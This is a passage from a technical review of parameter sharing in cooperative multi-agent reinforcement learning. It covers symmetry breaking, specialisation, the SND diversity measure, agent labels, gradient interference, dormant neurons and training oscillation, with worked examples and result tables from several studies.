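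Economists had studied this way of breaking symmetry long before it mattered for neural networks. In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Crawford and Haller analysed players who use precedents to reach and maintain coordination. In Bhaskar's *Breaking the Symmetry* (1997), players randomise at first, then follow a shared convention that assigns different future actions to those whose first actions differed. Cigler and Faltings extended the idea from two agents and one resource to many of each in *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers concluded in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (2014) that, for a class of repeated games with patient players, requiring everyone to use the same strategy essentially does not restrict the payoffs they can reach.

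Bhaskar also pointed out that players may have to coordinate on which convention to use. Repeating the successful action works in the XOR game, and so does switching every round, but if one agent repeats and the other switches, they choose the same action and earn nothing. A shared policy avoids this problem because both agents necessarily follow the same convention.

These results concern strategies that players could use, but training may not find them. Memory also takes longer to help when success is rare. If ten agents repeat Kuba and colleagues' game, see only the team's reward and choose at random, they need 512 rounds on average to succeed for the first time. Agents that perform a task only once have no earlier round to learn from.

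### Why changing one agent may not help

When a shared policy has stopped improving, giving one agent its own weights and training only that agent can fail to raise the team's reward. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a theorem about teams that have a common reward and interchangeable members all using the same strategy. The shared strategy is a local optimum if no small change made by all the agents together would raise the reward. The theorem shows that every such local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can raise the reward by changing only its own strategy, even drastically.

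The researchers illustrate this with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The reward is 1 if both taxis serve the same group and 2 if they split up, which is the XOR game with 1 added to every reward. The best shared strategy is for both taxis to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi keeps tossing a coin, the average stays at 1.5 whatever the other does. The average can rise only if both change their strategies. For example, if one taxi drives to work with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, they split up with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and the average reward rises to 1.52. If both move to 0.6, it falls to 1.48.

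The proof assumes that one agent could gain by switching to some action. Suppose every agent shifts a small amount of probability to that action. With ten agents and a shift of 0.001 each, exactly one agent's choice changes in about 1% of plays, and two or more choices change in only about 0.004%. By assumption, a change by exactly one agent raises the reward on average. If the shift is small enough, this gain outweighs any loss from several agents changing at once. The same small change to everyone's strategy would therefore have improved the team's reward, so the team was not at a local optimum.

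In practice, a trained network may not be at an exact local optimum. Emmons and colleagues proved an approximate version of the result for strategies close to one, where a single agent may gain a little by changing its strategy alone. The proof also requires that agents can move a tiny amount of probability to any single action. Many continuous controllers, such as those that draw a force from a normal distribution, cannot do this.

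A second theorem shows when agents can do better by changing their strategies together. Except in games where agents are indifferent in particular ways, a locally optimal common strategy stays locally optimal when the agents are allowed to differ if and only if it is deterministic. When the agents have to randomise, as the taxis do, some small joint change that makes them different will raise the reward.

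To estimate how often this happens, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. In games with random rewards, the best common strategy they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the game's size. In coordination games, where the highest rewards come from everyone choosing the same action, it never did. These results indicate that the XOR game is not a rare exception among small games, but the percentages are not estimates for robots or StarCraft units, because real tasks do not have random rewards.

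A deterministic shared policy can be stable even when a better arrangement exists. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action $a$, and slightly more if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$. All other combinations earn nothing. Robots with a shared policy can achieve the split with probability at most $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.39, so attempting it is better than choosing $a$ only if the split earns more than about 2.6. If it earns 1.1, the robots should all choose $a$, which gives up less than a tenth of the possible reward.

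### Which rewards favour specialisation

Whether a team needs its members to do different things depends largely on how the reward combines their efforts. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study agents that each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and a second function combines the scores into the team's reward. The researchers compare the best reward when agents may divide their efforts differently, $R_{\text{het}}$, with the best reward when all must divide them in the same way, $R_{\text{hom}}$. The difference is the gain from specialisation:

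$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

Suppose two agents face two tasks, the score for each task is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents split their effort evenly, both scores are 0.5, and so is the reward. If each agent takes a different task, both scores and the reward are 1, so specialising gains 0.5. If each score is instead the average of the two efforts, specialising gains nothing, because both scores are 0.5 either way.

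Amir and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. If no task's score falls as the agents' efforts become more equal, specialisation brings no gain. If every task's score rises as efforts become more unequal, and a higher score on any task always raises the team's reward, specialisation brings a gain unless the best identical plan is for everyone to work on one task. They also worked out all nine ways of using a minimum, mean or maximum to score each task and to combine the scores. When agents can divide their effort freely, specialisation brings a gain only if each task is scored by the maximum effort and the scores are combined by their minimum or mean.

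The theory requires agents to make identical efforts, which is stricter than having identical policies. If each agent must put all its effort into one task, the first example becomes the XOR game. Two agents that make the same choice earn 0, but agents sharing a policy that randomises earn 0.5 on average. Agents with a shared policy can therefore do better than the theory's identical teams.

Amir and colleagues tested the theory with agents that learn to move towards goals, where an agent's effort depends on how close it is to each goal. Separate networks had an advantage over a shared one only for the same two combinations. The theory also correctly predicted which rewards would favour separate networks in a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees. But the advantage of separate networks disappeared as the agents could observe more, including one another. Agents with a shared policy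 could then use their different observations to choose different goals.

### Measuring behavioural diversity

Rewards alone do not reveal how different a team's policies are. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok proposed a measure of behavioural diversity called System Neural Diversity, or SND. It compares the policies on the same observations, so it doesn't count differences in behaviour that arise only because agents see different things. The calculation has three steps:

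1. Let the team act in its environment, and collect a set $O$ of the observations that its members encounter.
2. Give each observation to two agents' policies, measure the distance $W$ between the resulting action distributions, and average over all observations to obtain $d(i,j)$.
3. Average this distance over all pairs of agents.

In symbols,

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} W\big(\pi_i(o), \pi_j(o)\big), \qquad \text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

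The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic agents, it is the difference between the forces they choose. The observations come from the team's own play because a network's output can be arbitrary in situations it was not trained on.

Consider a rowboat with two rowers on each side. Each rower applies a force between −1 and 1, and a forward push on the left turns the boat the opposite way from a forward push on the right. To turn as fast as possible, the rowers on one side should apply 1 and those on the other side −1. There are six pairs of rowers. The four pairs from opposite sides have a distance of 2, and the two pairs from the same side have a distance of 0:

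$$\text{SND} = \frac{4 \times 2 + 2 \times 0}{6} \approx 1.33.$$

The rowers know the boat's direction and the desired direction, but not which side they are on. When they share all parameters and have no labels, all four have the same policy, so SND is 0 and the forces from the two sides cancel on average.

A low SND among separate networks can indicate that the team does not need them. In the navigation task, SND was close to 0 when all agents had the same goal, and a shared network reached the same performance in much less time. Under full sharing, SND is 0 by construction, so it cannot indicate whether the team needs separate networks. The two robots carrying the unevenly loaded rod had an SND of 0 because they shared a policy, but they still moved in different ways.

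The measure can also detect a skill that does not show in the reward. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok trained two agents to travel north together, one of which could shelter the other from the wind. Without wind, agents with separate networks learned similar policies. After the researchers added a headwind, these agents learned to put the sheltering one in front, and their SND rose. When the wind stopped, they earned the same reward as agents with a shared policy but kept the formation, and they reached the maximum reward as soon as the wind returned. Agents with a shared policy never learned to shelter each other because they could not observe which of them had the right shape.

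### Why more diversity is not always better

The same research group trained rowers at different fixed SND values, using a method introduced in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024). The rowers did best at 1.33 and worse at 0.5 and 2. An SND of 2 is impossible with more than two rowers, because every pair would have to pull in fully opposite directions. Unconstrained separate networks found a solution similar to the one at 1.33, but took longer.

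The right amount of diversity does not guarantee a good policy, because SND measures how much the policies differ, not whether the differences are useful. Suppose one rower on each side applies 1 and the other applies −1. Four of the six pairs again have a distance of 2, so SND is again 1.33, but the forces on each side cancel and the boat does not turn.

A lower SND also does not always mean that agents are less specialised. If a team has two equal groups whose policies are a distance $x$ apart, SND is $xn/(2(n-1))$. It falls from $x$ with two agents to about $0.57x$ with eight, because a larger share of pairs have the same role. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok measured a similar decline in the navigation task with two goals, from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight. The larger teams had the same two roles, with more agents in each.

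Those extra agents can be valuable. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok warn that highly specialised agents may be unable to swap roles, so the team can suffer if one fails and no other has learned its job. When a task rewards agents for making the same choice, as in the game with two corridors, any difference between their policies also lowers their chance of matching.

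## Agent labels and gradient interference: what a shared network can represent but fails to learn

An agent label removes the limit that identical policies face in the XOR game. A shared network can choose the first action when its label input is (1, 0) and the second when it is (0, 1), so the team earns 1 every time. Terry and colleagues' theorem applies to every game, but training does not always find the policies that a label makes possible.

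### One policy for any team

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that no two agents can ever receive the same observation. Every observation then identifies the agent that received it.
2. Define a single policy that gives each observation the action probabilities of the agent it belongs to. Every agent then acts exactly as it would under its own policy.
3. If the agents' observations do overlap, attach the label $i$ to every observation of agent $i$. Labelled observations cannot overlap, so step 2 applies.

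In symbols, the single policy is

$$\pi\big(a \mid (o,i)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid o).$$

A shared policy that takes each agent's label as input can represent any set of individual policies, including the best set, so it can achieve as high a return as the best separate policies.

Terry and colleagues describe this as a proof of convergence to optimal policies, but it contains no learning algorithm and shows only that a suitable policy exists. It also treats the policy as an arbitrary function, such as a table with one row for each labelled observation. A large enough neural network can approximate any such table, but changing one of its weights during training can affect every agent in many situations, whereas changing a table row affects only one agent in one situation.

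A one-hot label also has only a limited effect on the network's first layer. If $W$ holds the weights for the observation and $b$ is a constant, the output of that layer for agent $i$ is

$$h = \phi(Wo + u_i + b),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function and $u_i$ holds the weights attached to agent $i$'s label. All agents use the same $W$, and the label only adds a constant to the input of each neuron. To make two agents respond in opposite ways to the same observation, the network can use these constants to switch neurons on for one agent and off for the other. A common choice of $\phi$ outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so a constant of −10 switches off a neuron whose other inputs never add up to more than 10. Label weights usually start small, so training has to build up constants of this size.

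The form of the label can affect training, although it doesn't affect the proof. Terry and colleagues compared four ways of labelling image observations, such as adding an all-black or all-white layer to the image or inverting its colours. Two similar methods worked consistently across the five games they tried.

### How one agent's update can undo another's

Gradient interference occurs when an update that helps one agent changes shared weights in a way that harms another. Researchers usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between the two agents' gradients:

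$$\cos(g_1,g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To see why it matters, consider a small shared step $\alpha(g_1+g_2)$. It changes agent 1's expected return by approximately

$$\Delta J_1 \approx \alpha\, g_1\cdot(g_1+g_2) = \alpha\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1\cdot g_2\big).$$

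Agent 1's own gradient contributes $\lVert g_1\rVert^2$, which is never negative, and agent 2's gradient contributes $g_1 \cdot g_2$, which has the same sign as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. *CORD* (2026) uses the same reasoning to define conflict between two training objectives for a single language-model agent.

If the two gradients are equally long, each agent's progress is $1+\cos(g_1,g_2)$ times what its own gradient alone would give, so a cosine of −0.8 leaves a fifth of the progress. If the lengths differ, the shared update can lower one agent's return. At a cosine of −0.5, this happens to agent 1 if $g_2$ is more than twice as long as $g_1$.

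A network with two weights shows how this can stop a label from working. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 for choosing the first action, agent 2 earns 1 for choosing the second, and both receive the same observation, $x = 10$. The label $\ell$ is +1 for agent 1 and −1 for agent 2. The network chooses the first action with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+v\ell)}}.$$

A good solution exists. With $w=0$ and $v=5$, each agent chooses its correct action with probability 0.993. Training starts from $w=v=0$, where both agents choose at random, and the gradients with respect to $(w,v)$ are

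$$g_1 = (2.5,\ 0.25), \qquad g_2 = (-2.5,\ 0.25), \qquad g_1+g_2 = (0,\ 0.5).$$

The cosine is −0.98. After one step of size 0.1, each agent in the shared network chooses its correct action with probability 0.51. With separate networks, the same step raises the probability to 0.93. The shared network needs about 87 steps to reach 0.93.

The two gradients nearly cancel because the observation is ten times as large as the label, so most of each gradient is on the observation's weight, which the two agents push in opposite directions. With a one-hot label, each agent would have its own label weight, and the cosine between the gradients would be $-x^2/(x^2+1)$, which is −0.99 when the observation $x$ is 10 and zero when there is no observation.

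Some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient. Adam would remove most of the delay in this example because the gradient for $v$ is small but always has the same sign. Dividing helps less when the small gradient is also noisy.

### What a cosine can hide

A single cosine between two agents' gradients, computed over the whole network, can miss a conflict in one part of it. If the gradients agree in one layer and are equally strongly opposed in another, the overall cosine is zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) studies a related case, one network learning several subjects, including mathematics and question answering. The conflicts were concentrated in particular parts of the network, but the cosines were small even there, and the paper treats them only as a hint about where interference occurs.

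The lowest possible average cosine also depends on the size of the team. If $n$ gradients have the same length and an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the squared length of their sum is proportional to $1+(n-1)c$. This cannot be negative, so $c$ cannot be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, the value at which the gradients cancel completely. That value is −1 for two agents and about −0.07 for 16. In a large team, an average cosine close to zero can therefore mean that the update almost vanishes.

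Sampling noise also moves measured cosines towards zero. If each agent's gradient estimate contains independent noise three times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.8 will appear as about −0.08.

A negative cosine, even an accurate one, shows that agents need opposing changes to the weights they share, but not whether the network could satisfy them all. Without its label input, the two-weight network has gradients of 2.5 and −2.5 and a cosine of −1, and no amount of training can satisfy both agents. Adding the label changes the cosine only to −0.98, although a nearly perfect solution then exists.

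### Blind-particle Spread

Christianos and colleagues looked for such evidence in Blind-particle Spread, where agents must reach landmarks of their own colour without seeing what colour they are. They kept the team at ten agents and increased the number of colours from one to eight. In this version, each colour group also had its own kind of observation, as if its members carried different sensors. Rewards were frequent, and each agent only had to learn to move towards one colour, which agents with separate networks did easily. A shared network with labels had all the information it needed, but its returns dropped sharply with as few as three colours.

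One possible explanation was that the network was too small to hold several policies. The original had two layers of 128 neurons, and Christianos and colleagues widened them so that the number of weights grew in proportion to the number of colours. With eight colours, the network had 401 neurons per layer and about 144,000 weights, as many as eight of the original networks, but it still failed to learn the task. They concluded that capacity was not the problem and conjectured that learning for some agents interfered with learning for others. They reached this conjecture by elimination and did not report the cosines between the agents' gradients.

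They also trained larger teams. The table gives each team's best total return, averaged over runs. Values closer to zero are better. In the last two rows, the colour groups again had different kinds of observation.

| Agents of each colour | Separate networks | Full sharing | Full sharing with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | −190 | −612 | −221 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −385 | −1,301 | −444 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | −401 | −1,438 | −547 |
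| 2, 2, 2, 15, 9 | −388 | −1,339 | −722 |
| 5, 5, 5 (different observations) | −188 | −571 | −293 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 (different observations) | −398 | −1,423 | −948 |

Labels always helped, and with three colours and one kind of observation they closed more than 90% of the gap between full sharing and separate networks. The number of colours mattered more than the number of agents. With three colours, the labelled network's return was 17% worse than that of separate networks for 15 agents and 15% worse for 30. With 30 agents split equally among five colours, it was 36% worse.

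The labelled network did even worse when the groups were uneven. This could be because the shared update sums over agents, so 15 agents of one colour contribute far more than two agents of another. But *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reran the first four tasks with the original code and did not find this pattern. Its labelled network scored −835 with five equal groups and −781 with uneven ones, and both results varied widely between runs.

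The rerun did confirm the effect of the number of colours. With three colours, the labelled network came within about 5% of separate networks, but with five its returns were roughly twice as bad.

### Choosing different actions or the same one

Tessera and colleagues measured gradients in two small games with $n$ agents and $n$ actions. In the Specialisation game, an agent earns $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of agents that chose its action, including itself. In the Synchronisation game, it earns $1/(n-k+1)$, so everyone earns 1 if all agents choose the same action. An episode lasts ten rounds, and each agent observes all agents' actions from the previous round.

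The researchers trained small networks for 10,000 steps with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. They kept the total number of weights similar across the three arrangements, at about 18,000 with 16 agents. The table gives the average reward over ten runs.

| Agents | Specialisation: separate | Specialisation: shared | Specialisation: labelled | Synchronisation: separate | Synchronisation: shared | Synchronisation: labelled |
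|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Separate networks did best in the first game and full sharing did best in the second. The labelled network came between them in both, except with two agents in the Synchronisation game, where its lead over separate networks was within the margin of error.

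In Specialisation, agents that choose the same action share a reward of 1, so multiplying the average reward by the number of agents gives the number of different actions the team chose. Teams of 16 chose one action under full sharing, about two with labels and about ten with separate networks. Labelled teams of eight also chose only about two.

But ten different actions is what 16 agents would produce by chance. If all agents choose uniformly at random, the expected reward in the Specialisation game is

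$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^n,$$

which is 0.64 for 16 agents, the same as the score of the separate networks. With two agents, chance gives 0.75 and separate networks scored 0.88, so they had learned something. With 16, their score gives no sign that they had learned to divide up the actions. In the Synchronisation game, separate networks scored no better than chance with four or more agents. The table therefore exaggerates how well separate networks learn to specialise in large teams.

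Full sharing also scored lower than the 0.64 that 16 agents with identical policies would earn by choosing actions at random. Its score of 0.06 means that all 16 agents took the same action.

To find out why labels helped so little, Tessera and colleagues gave the network only the label, without the observation. The agents didn't need the observation, because each could earn 1 every round by sticking to an action no other agent used. Rewards in the Specialisation game rose at every team size. The cosines between the agents' gradients were negative with the observation and close to zero without it. The two-weight network with a one-hot label behaves the same way.

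In a one-round version of the game, where agents have no earlier round to observe, the labelled network stayed close to the maximum reward with up to 32 agents. A shared network can therefore learn many different actions from labels, but adding an observation that all agents share can prevent this.

These experiments support the interference explanation, but they do not prove that conflicting gradients caused the whole loss. The observation also makes the task harder because it changes as the other agents learn and, with 16 agents, takes up 256 inputs. Input size can't be the only reason, because removing the observation also helped teams of two and four, whose observations are small. Most tasks require agents to respond to what they see, so discarding observations is not a general remedy.

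The labelled network also failed in Dispersion, a simulation in which four agents must collect four pieces of food and do best by each going to a different one. Separate networks learned the best policy, but a shared network did not, even after Tessera and colleagues doubled its training time. As in Blind-particle Spread, more capacity did not solve the problem. In another test, they gave the shared network as many weights as the larger model they were proposing, and it still did worse.

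### When a label is enough

Adding a label was enough for the shared network to match separate networks on the narrow bridge, where two agents have to pass each other. Fu and colleagues trained the labelled network three times, and it reached the best possible score each time. They see labels and separate networks as two ways of giving each agent its own policy, and think separate weights distinguish the agents more strongly but can be harder to train.

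The bridge task requires the agents to behave differently only briefly. Once one agent has stepped aside, their positions differ and both can follow the same rule. The task also involves only two agents, and Fu and colleagues gave every method enough data to finish learning.

Frequent rewards may help too. Tessera and colleagues found that labelled sharing performed about as well as separate networks when two or four agents had to navigate to different goals, and they attribute this to rewards that track every bit of progress. But agents in Blind-particle Spread also receive frequent rewards, and labels were not enough with five colours.

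The results are consistent with one another if the difficulty depends on how many different responses the shared weights must give to the same observation. In the one-round Specialisation game, 32 agents need 32 different actions, but there is no observation, so the label weights alone can determine each agent's action. On the bridge, the network needs two different responses, and only until one agent gives way. In Blind-particle Spread, every additional colour requires another response to almost everything an agent sees. The labelled network nearly matched separate networks with three colours but did much worse than them with five. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in algorithm and amount of training.

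Labels also helped on most of the StarCraft maps. If units there mostly need to behave alike, their gradients may usually agree, so the label only has to provide small corrections.

Separate networks remove interference between agents, but gradients can still conflict within one agent. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) deals with one such conflict, in which an agent's own reward and the team's reward lead to different updates to its weights.

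### Futile and dormant neurons

*GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of gradient conflict in individual neurons. It calls a neuron futile when its updates cancel because different agents' gradients conflict. The observation weight in the two-weight example has the same problem, since it receives 2.5 from one agent and −2.5 from the other and stays at zero. Qin and colleagues found that futile neurons make learning less efficient and policies less diverse, so they give conflicting groups of agents separate copies of each futile neuron.

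*HPS* shows that agents' gradients can conflict overall but still agree on part of the update. A neuron's weights form a vector whose direction determines which combinations of inputs activate the neuron and whose length determines how strongly it responds. The paper splits each gradient into a part that turns this vector and a part that changes its length. The agents' gradients largely agreed on the direction but conflicted on the length.

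For example, suppose one agent's gradient would lengthen a neuron's weight vector by 1 and turn it by 0.5, and another's would shorten it by 1 and turn it by 0.5 the same way. The cosine between the two gradients is −0.6, although both would turn the vector identically. Giving each agent its own neuron would resolve the conflict over length, but it would also stop the agents from pooling their information about direction.

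A neuron is dormant if its output is close to zero for nearly all inputs, whereas a futile neuron can be highly active. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) studied dormant neurons in a shared policy for three simulated drones that provide emergency communications after a disaster. The drones' task changed eight times during training as the users' needs shifted. In a standard MAPPO network, 40% to 45% of the neurons were dormant, and they stayed dormant when the task changed.

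Sharing makes dormant neurons harder to identify, because a neuron can be inactive for one agent's observations and active for another's. This was true of 5% to 18% of the neurons in the drones' policy network. Many dormant neurons were also still learning. In the first policy layer, about 45% of neurons were dormant, but only about 17% had gradients close to zero.

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of reinitializing the weights of some of these neurons at regular intervals. The table gives the average return over two runs.

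| Neurons reset | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 58.1 |
| All dormant neurons | 39.4 |
| Dormant neurons with almost no gradient, judged from one drone's data | 64.5 |
| Dormant neurons with almost no gradient, judged from all drones' data | 72.6 |

Resetting every dormant neuron was worse than doing nothing, because it erased what some of them were learning. The best results came from using the whole team's data to find the neurons that were neither active nor learning, and resetting only those.

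Qiu and colleagues attribute the dormancy to the changing task. All the methods they compared use a shared policy, so without a comparison with separate networks, the results are not evidence that conflict between agents makes neurons dormant. Dormancy did not always lower the return. When the task stayed the same, the standard network still had 40% to 45% dormant neurons but had a return of 83.4, compared with 78.4 for the version with selective resets.

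Other studies also give reasons not to treat a count of inactive neurons as a measure of interference. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that such counts become less informative in more complex networks, although they do not study teams of agents. In multi-agent training, *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that networks with memory stayed able to learn without resets, even with many more updates from the same data. Many multi-agent systems use such networks, so the high dormancy in the drone policy, which had no memory, may not be typical.

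## Training oscillation: when all agents change at once

In training oscillation, the policy or the return swings back and forth across updates instead of settling. This can happen even without gradient interference, when all the agents need the same change. Suppose ten delivery robots share a policy and all use one crowded corridor. Each robot would do better in a second, empty corridor, so the next update sends all ten there. The second corridor is then crowded, and the following update sends them back.

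### Telling oscillation apart from other problems

Noisy gradients also make a policy fluctuate, because each update contains some random error. Larger batches reduce these fluctuations but do not stop the oscillation caused by agents changing at once, which can continue even with exact gradients. A smaller step size reduces both, so an improvement after lowering it does not show which one was present.

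Some unevenness in training curves comes from measurement rather than learning. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) attributed swings after convergence in the particle environment to random test conditions. They traced another apparent oscillation, in a plot of return against running time, to small differences in speed between runs.

Non-stationarity can cause oscillation, but it doesn't always. If robot B gradually switches from the left corridor to the right one and stays there, robot A's environment has changed without oscillating. A smooth training curve also doesn't prove that a policy is good. A shared policy can settle steadily at its limit of 0.5 in the XOR game, and cooperation under a shared policy can collapse without oscillation.

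### Two opposed claims

*Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of a paper by Terry and colleagues, argues that centralised training reduces the back-and-forth between learners that must keep relearning what the others do. A November 2020 revision, *Revisiting Parameter Sharing In Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes information as oscillating between the agents.

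The argument rests on a model in which each agent needs a certain amount of information $C$ about each teammate. If it already has an amount $I$, one step of learning adds at most

$$K\,(C - I),$$

where $K$ measures how centralised the training is. The agent then loses some information, because the teammate has been learning too. Full sharing has the highest value, $K = 1$, since every agent always has the others' latest policy.

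The paper derives a lower bound on the number of steps that learning takes. For three agents and the paper's illustrative values, the bound is about 700 steps at $K = 0.01$, 67 at $K = 0.1$ and 1.5 at $K = 1$. This shows that weakly centralised learning must be slow in the model, but not that fully centralised learning is fast, because a lower bound does not limit how many steps learning can take. The model also contains no rewards or gradients, so it cannot represent an update that overshoots.

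The paper's experiments on pursuit and two other tasks favoured parameter sharing. The researchers trained 11 single-agent algorithms with and without it, and the best algorithm with sharing did better than both the best without it and MADDPG. But they measured reward and learning speed, not oscillation, and a shared network also trains on more data, which could explain the better results.

Zhong and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, linking heavy reliance on parameter sharing to unstable training and a lack of convergence guarantees. Most of their detailed argument concerns simultaneous updates, in which no agent accounts for how the others are about to change. Sharing gives every agent the others' current policy, but each agent needs to allow for the policy they will have after the update.

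### A game in which both agents switch

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game for two agents, who receive a common reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose both agents start with action 0 and earn 0. Each would earn 2 by switching alone, so both switch and the reward falls to −1. Now each would earn 2 by switching back alone, so both switch back. If they always update together, the reward alternates between 0 and −1 indefinitely. If they update in turn, agent 1 switches to action 1, the reward rises to 2, and agent 2 has no reason to change.

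Zhong and colleagues proved that the first drop also occurs when the agents randomise. Suppose both choose action 0 with probability above 0.6, and each then switches to the best reply to the other's old policy. Both now choose action 1, and the reward falls to −1, the lowest possible. If the starting probability is 0.7, the expected reward before the switch is 0.75.

The two agents in this example have separate policies, so the cycle can occur without shared weights. But agents with separate policies can avoid the cycle by moving at different times or in different directions, which agents sharing one policy without agent labels cannot do.

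### How the step size matters

Policy-gradient methods usually take small steps instead of jumping to the best reply. If both agents share a policy that chooses action 0 with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$J(p) = 4p(1-p) - (1-p)^2 = -1 + 6p - 5p^2.$$

The agents' return peaks at 0.8, when $p = 0.6$. Each of the two agents contributes a gradient of $3-5p$, so the summed gradient is $6-10p$. Because the two contributions are identical, the gradients do not interfere.

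With step size $\alpha$, the update is $p \leftarrow p + \alpha(6-10p)$, which multiplies the distance from the peak at 0.6 by $1-10\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 0.1, the policy approaches the peak from one side. If $\alpha$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the policy overshoots, but by less each time. Above 0.2, each overshoot is larger than the last, until $p$ reaches the limits of 0 and 1. The table shows the first three updates from $p = 0.7$.

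| Step size | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.613 |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.588 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.263 |

At a step size of 0.20 the policy swings forever, but the expected reward is 0.75 at both ends of the swing. A plot of the return would be flat, so detecting this oscillation requires a record of the action probabilities.

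Averaging the two gradients instead of summing them halves every step, which doubles both limits, to 0.2 and 0.4. The limits also depend on how the network represents the policy. If $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and training changes $\theta$, the limits near the peak are about 1.7 and 3.5 for the summed gradient. More agents can make the limits much lower. If ten agents play this game in all 45 pairs and the team earns the total, the summed gradient is 45 times as large, and training that updates $p$ directly overshoots at step sizes above about 0.002.

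Now suppose the agents have separate policies and choose action 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The expected reward is

$$J(p,q) = -1 + 3p + 3q - 5pq,$$

so agent 1's gradient is $3-5q$ and agent 2's is $3-5p$. Both are zero when $p = q = 0.6$, but this point is a peak only for agents that move together. If one probability rises and the other falls by the same amount, the reward increases. Each simultaneous update multiplies the difference between $p$ and $q$ by $1+5\alpha$, so even a small difference grows.

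For example, if the agents start at 0.61 and 0.59 with a step size of 0.05, they reach opposite actions and a reward of 2 after 19 updates. A shared policy with the same step size settles at 0.8. A small step therefore prevents the oscillation in this game but cannot remove the limit caused by identical policies.

### When sharing does damp the swings

The two-corridor game shows the effect Terry and colleagues had in mind. Two robots earn 1 if they choose the same corridor. Suppose robot A goes left with probability 0.7 and robot B with probability 0.3. Each gains by moving towards the other's preference. With a step size of 1, A moves to 0.3 and B to 0.7, and the next update swaps them back. They keep swapping because each robot adapts to the other's probability from before the update.

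Sharing makes this swing impossible. If both robots start at 0.7, the same step takes them to 1, and they always match.

Kuba and colleagues give another example of separate policies that fail, even within a trust region. Two agents choose numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and receive a reward of $a_1a_2$. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Agent 1's mean is −0.25 and agent 2's is 0.25, so the expected reward is their product, −0.0625. Agent 1 gains by raising its mean, because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 gains by lowering its mean, because agent 1's is negative.

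The trust region that Kuba and colleagues use lets each mean move by at most 1. If both agents move that far at once, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 responds to its new mean, they reach 0.75 and 1.25, and the reward rises to 0.94. A shared mean would also avoid the failure, because the two agents' means could never have opposite signs. From 0.25, a move of 1 would take both to 1.25 and raise the expected reward to 1.56.

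The two claims therefore apply to different kinds of swing. Full sharing without labels prevents agents from swinging in opposite directions, which helps when they need to act alike. They can still all swing together, and when they need to act differently, they lack the differences that would let them break out of that swing. With labels, a shared network can produce either kind of swing, depending on how strongly the agents' updates affect one another.

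### Why clipping each agent is not enough

PPO's clipping limits how much an update gains by changing one agent's action probabilities, but the team's behaviour depends on the joint probability. The ratio of a joint action's new probability to its old one is the product of the agents' ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i.$$

If each agent's probability ratio is limited to 1.2, ten agents can make a joint action $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as likely. Keeping the joint ratio below 1.2 would require a limit of about 1.018 per agent.

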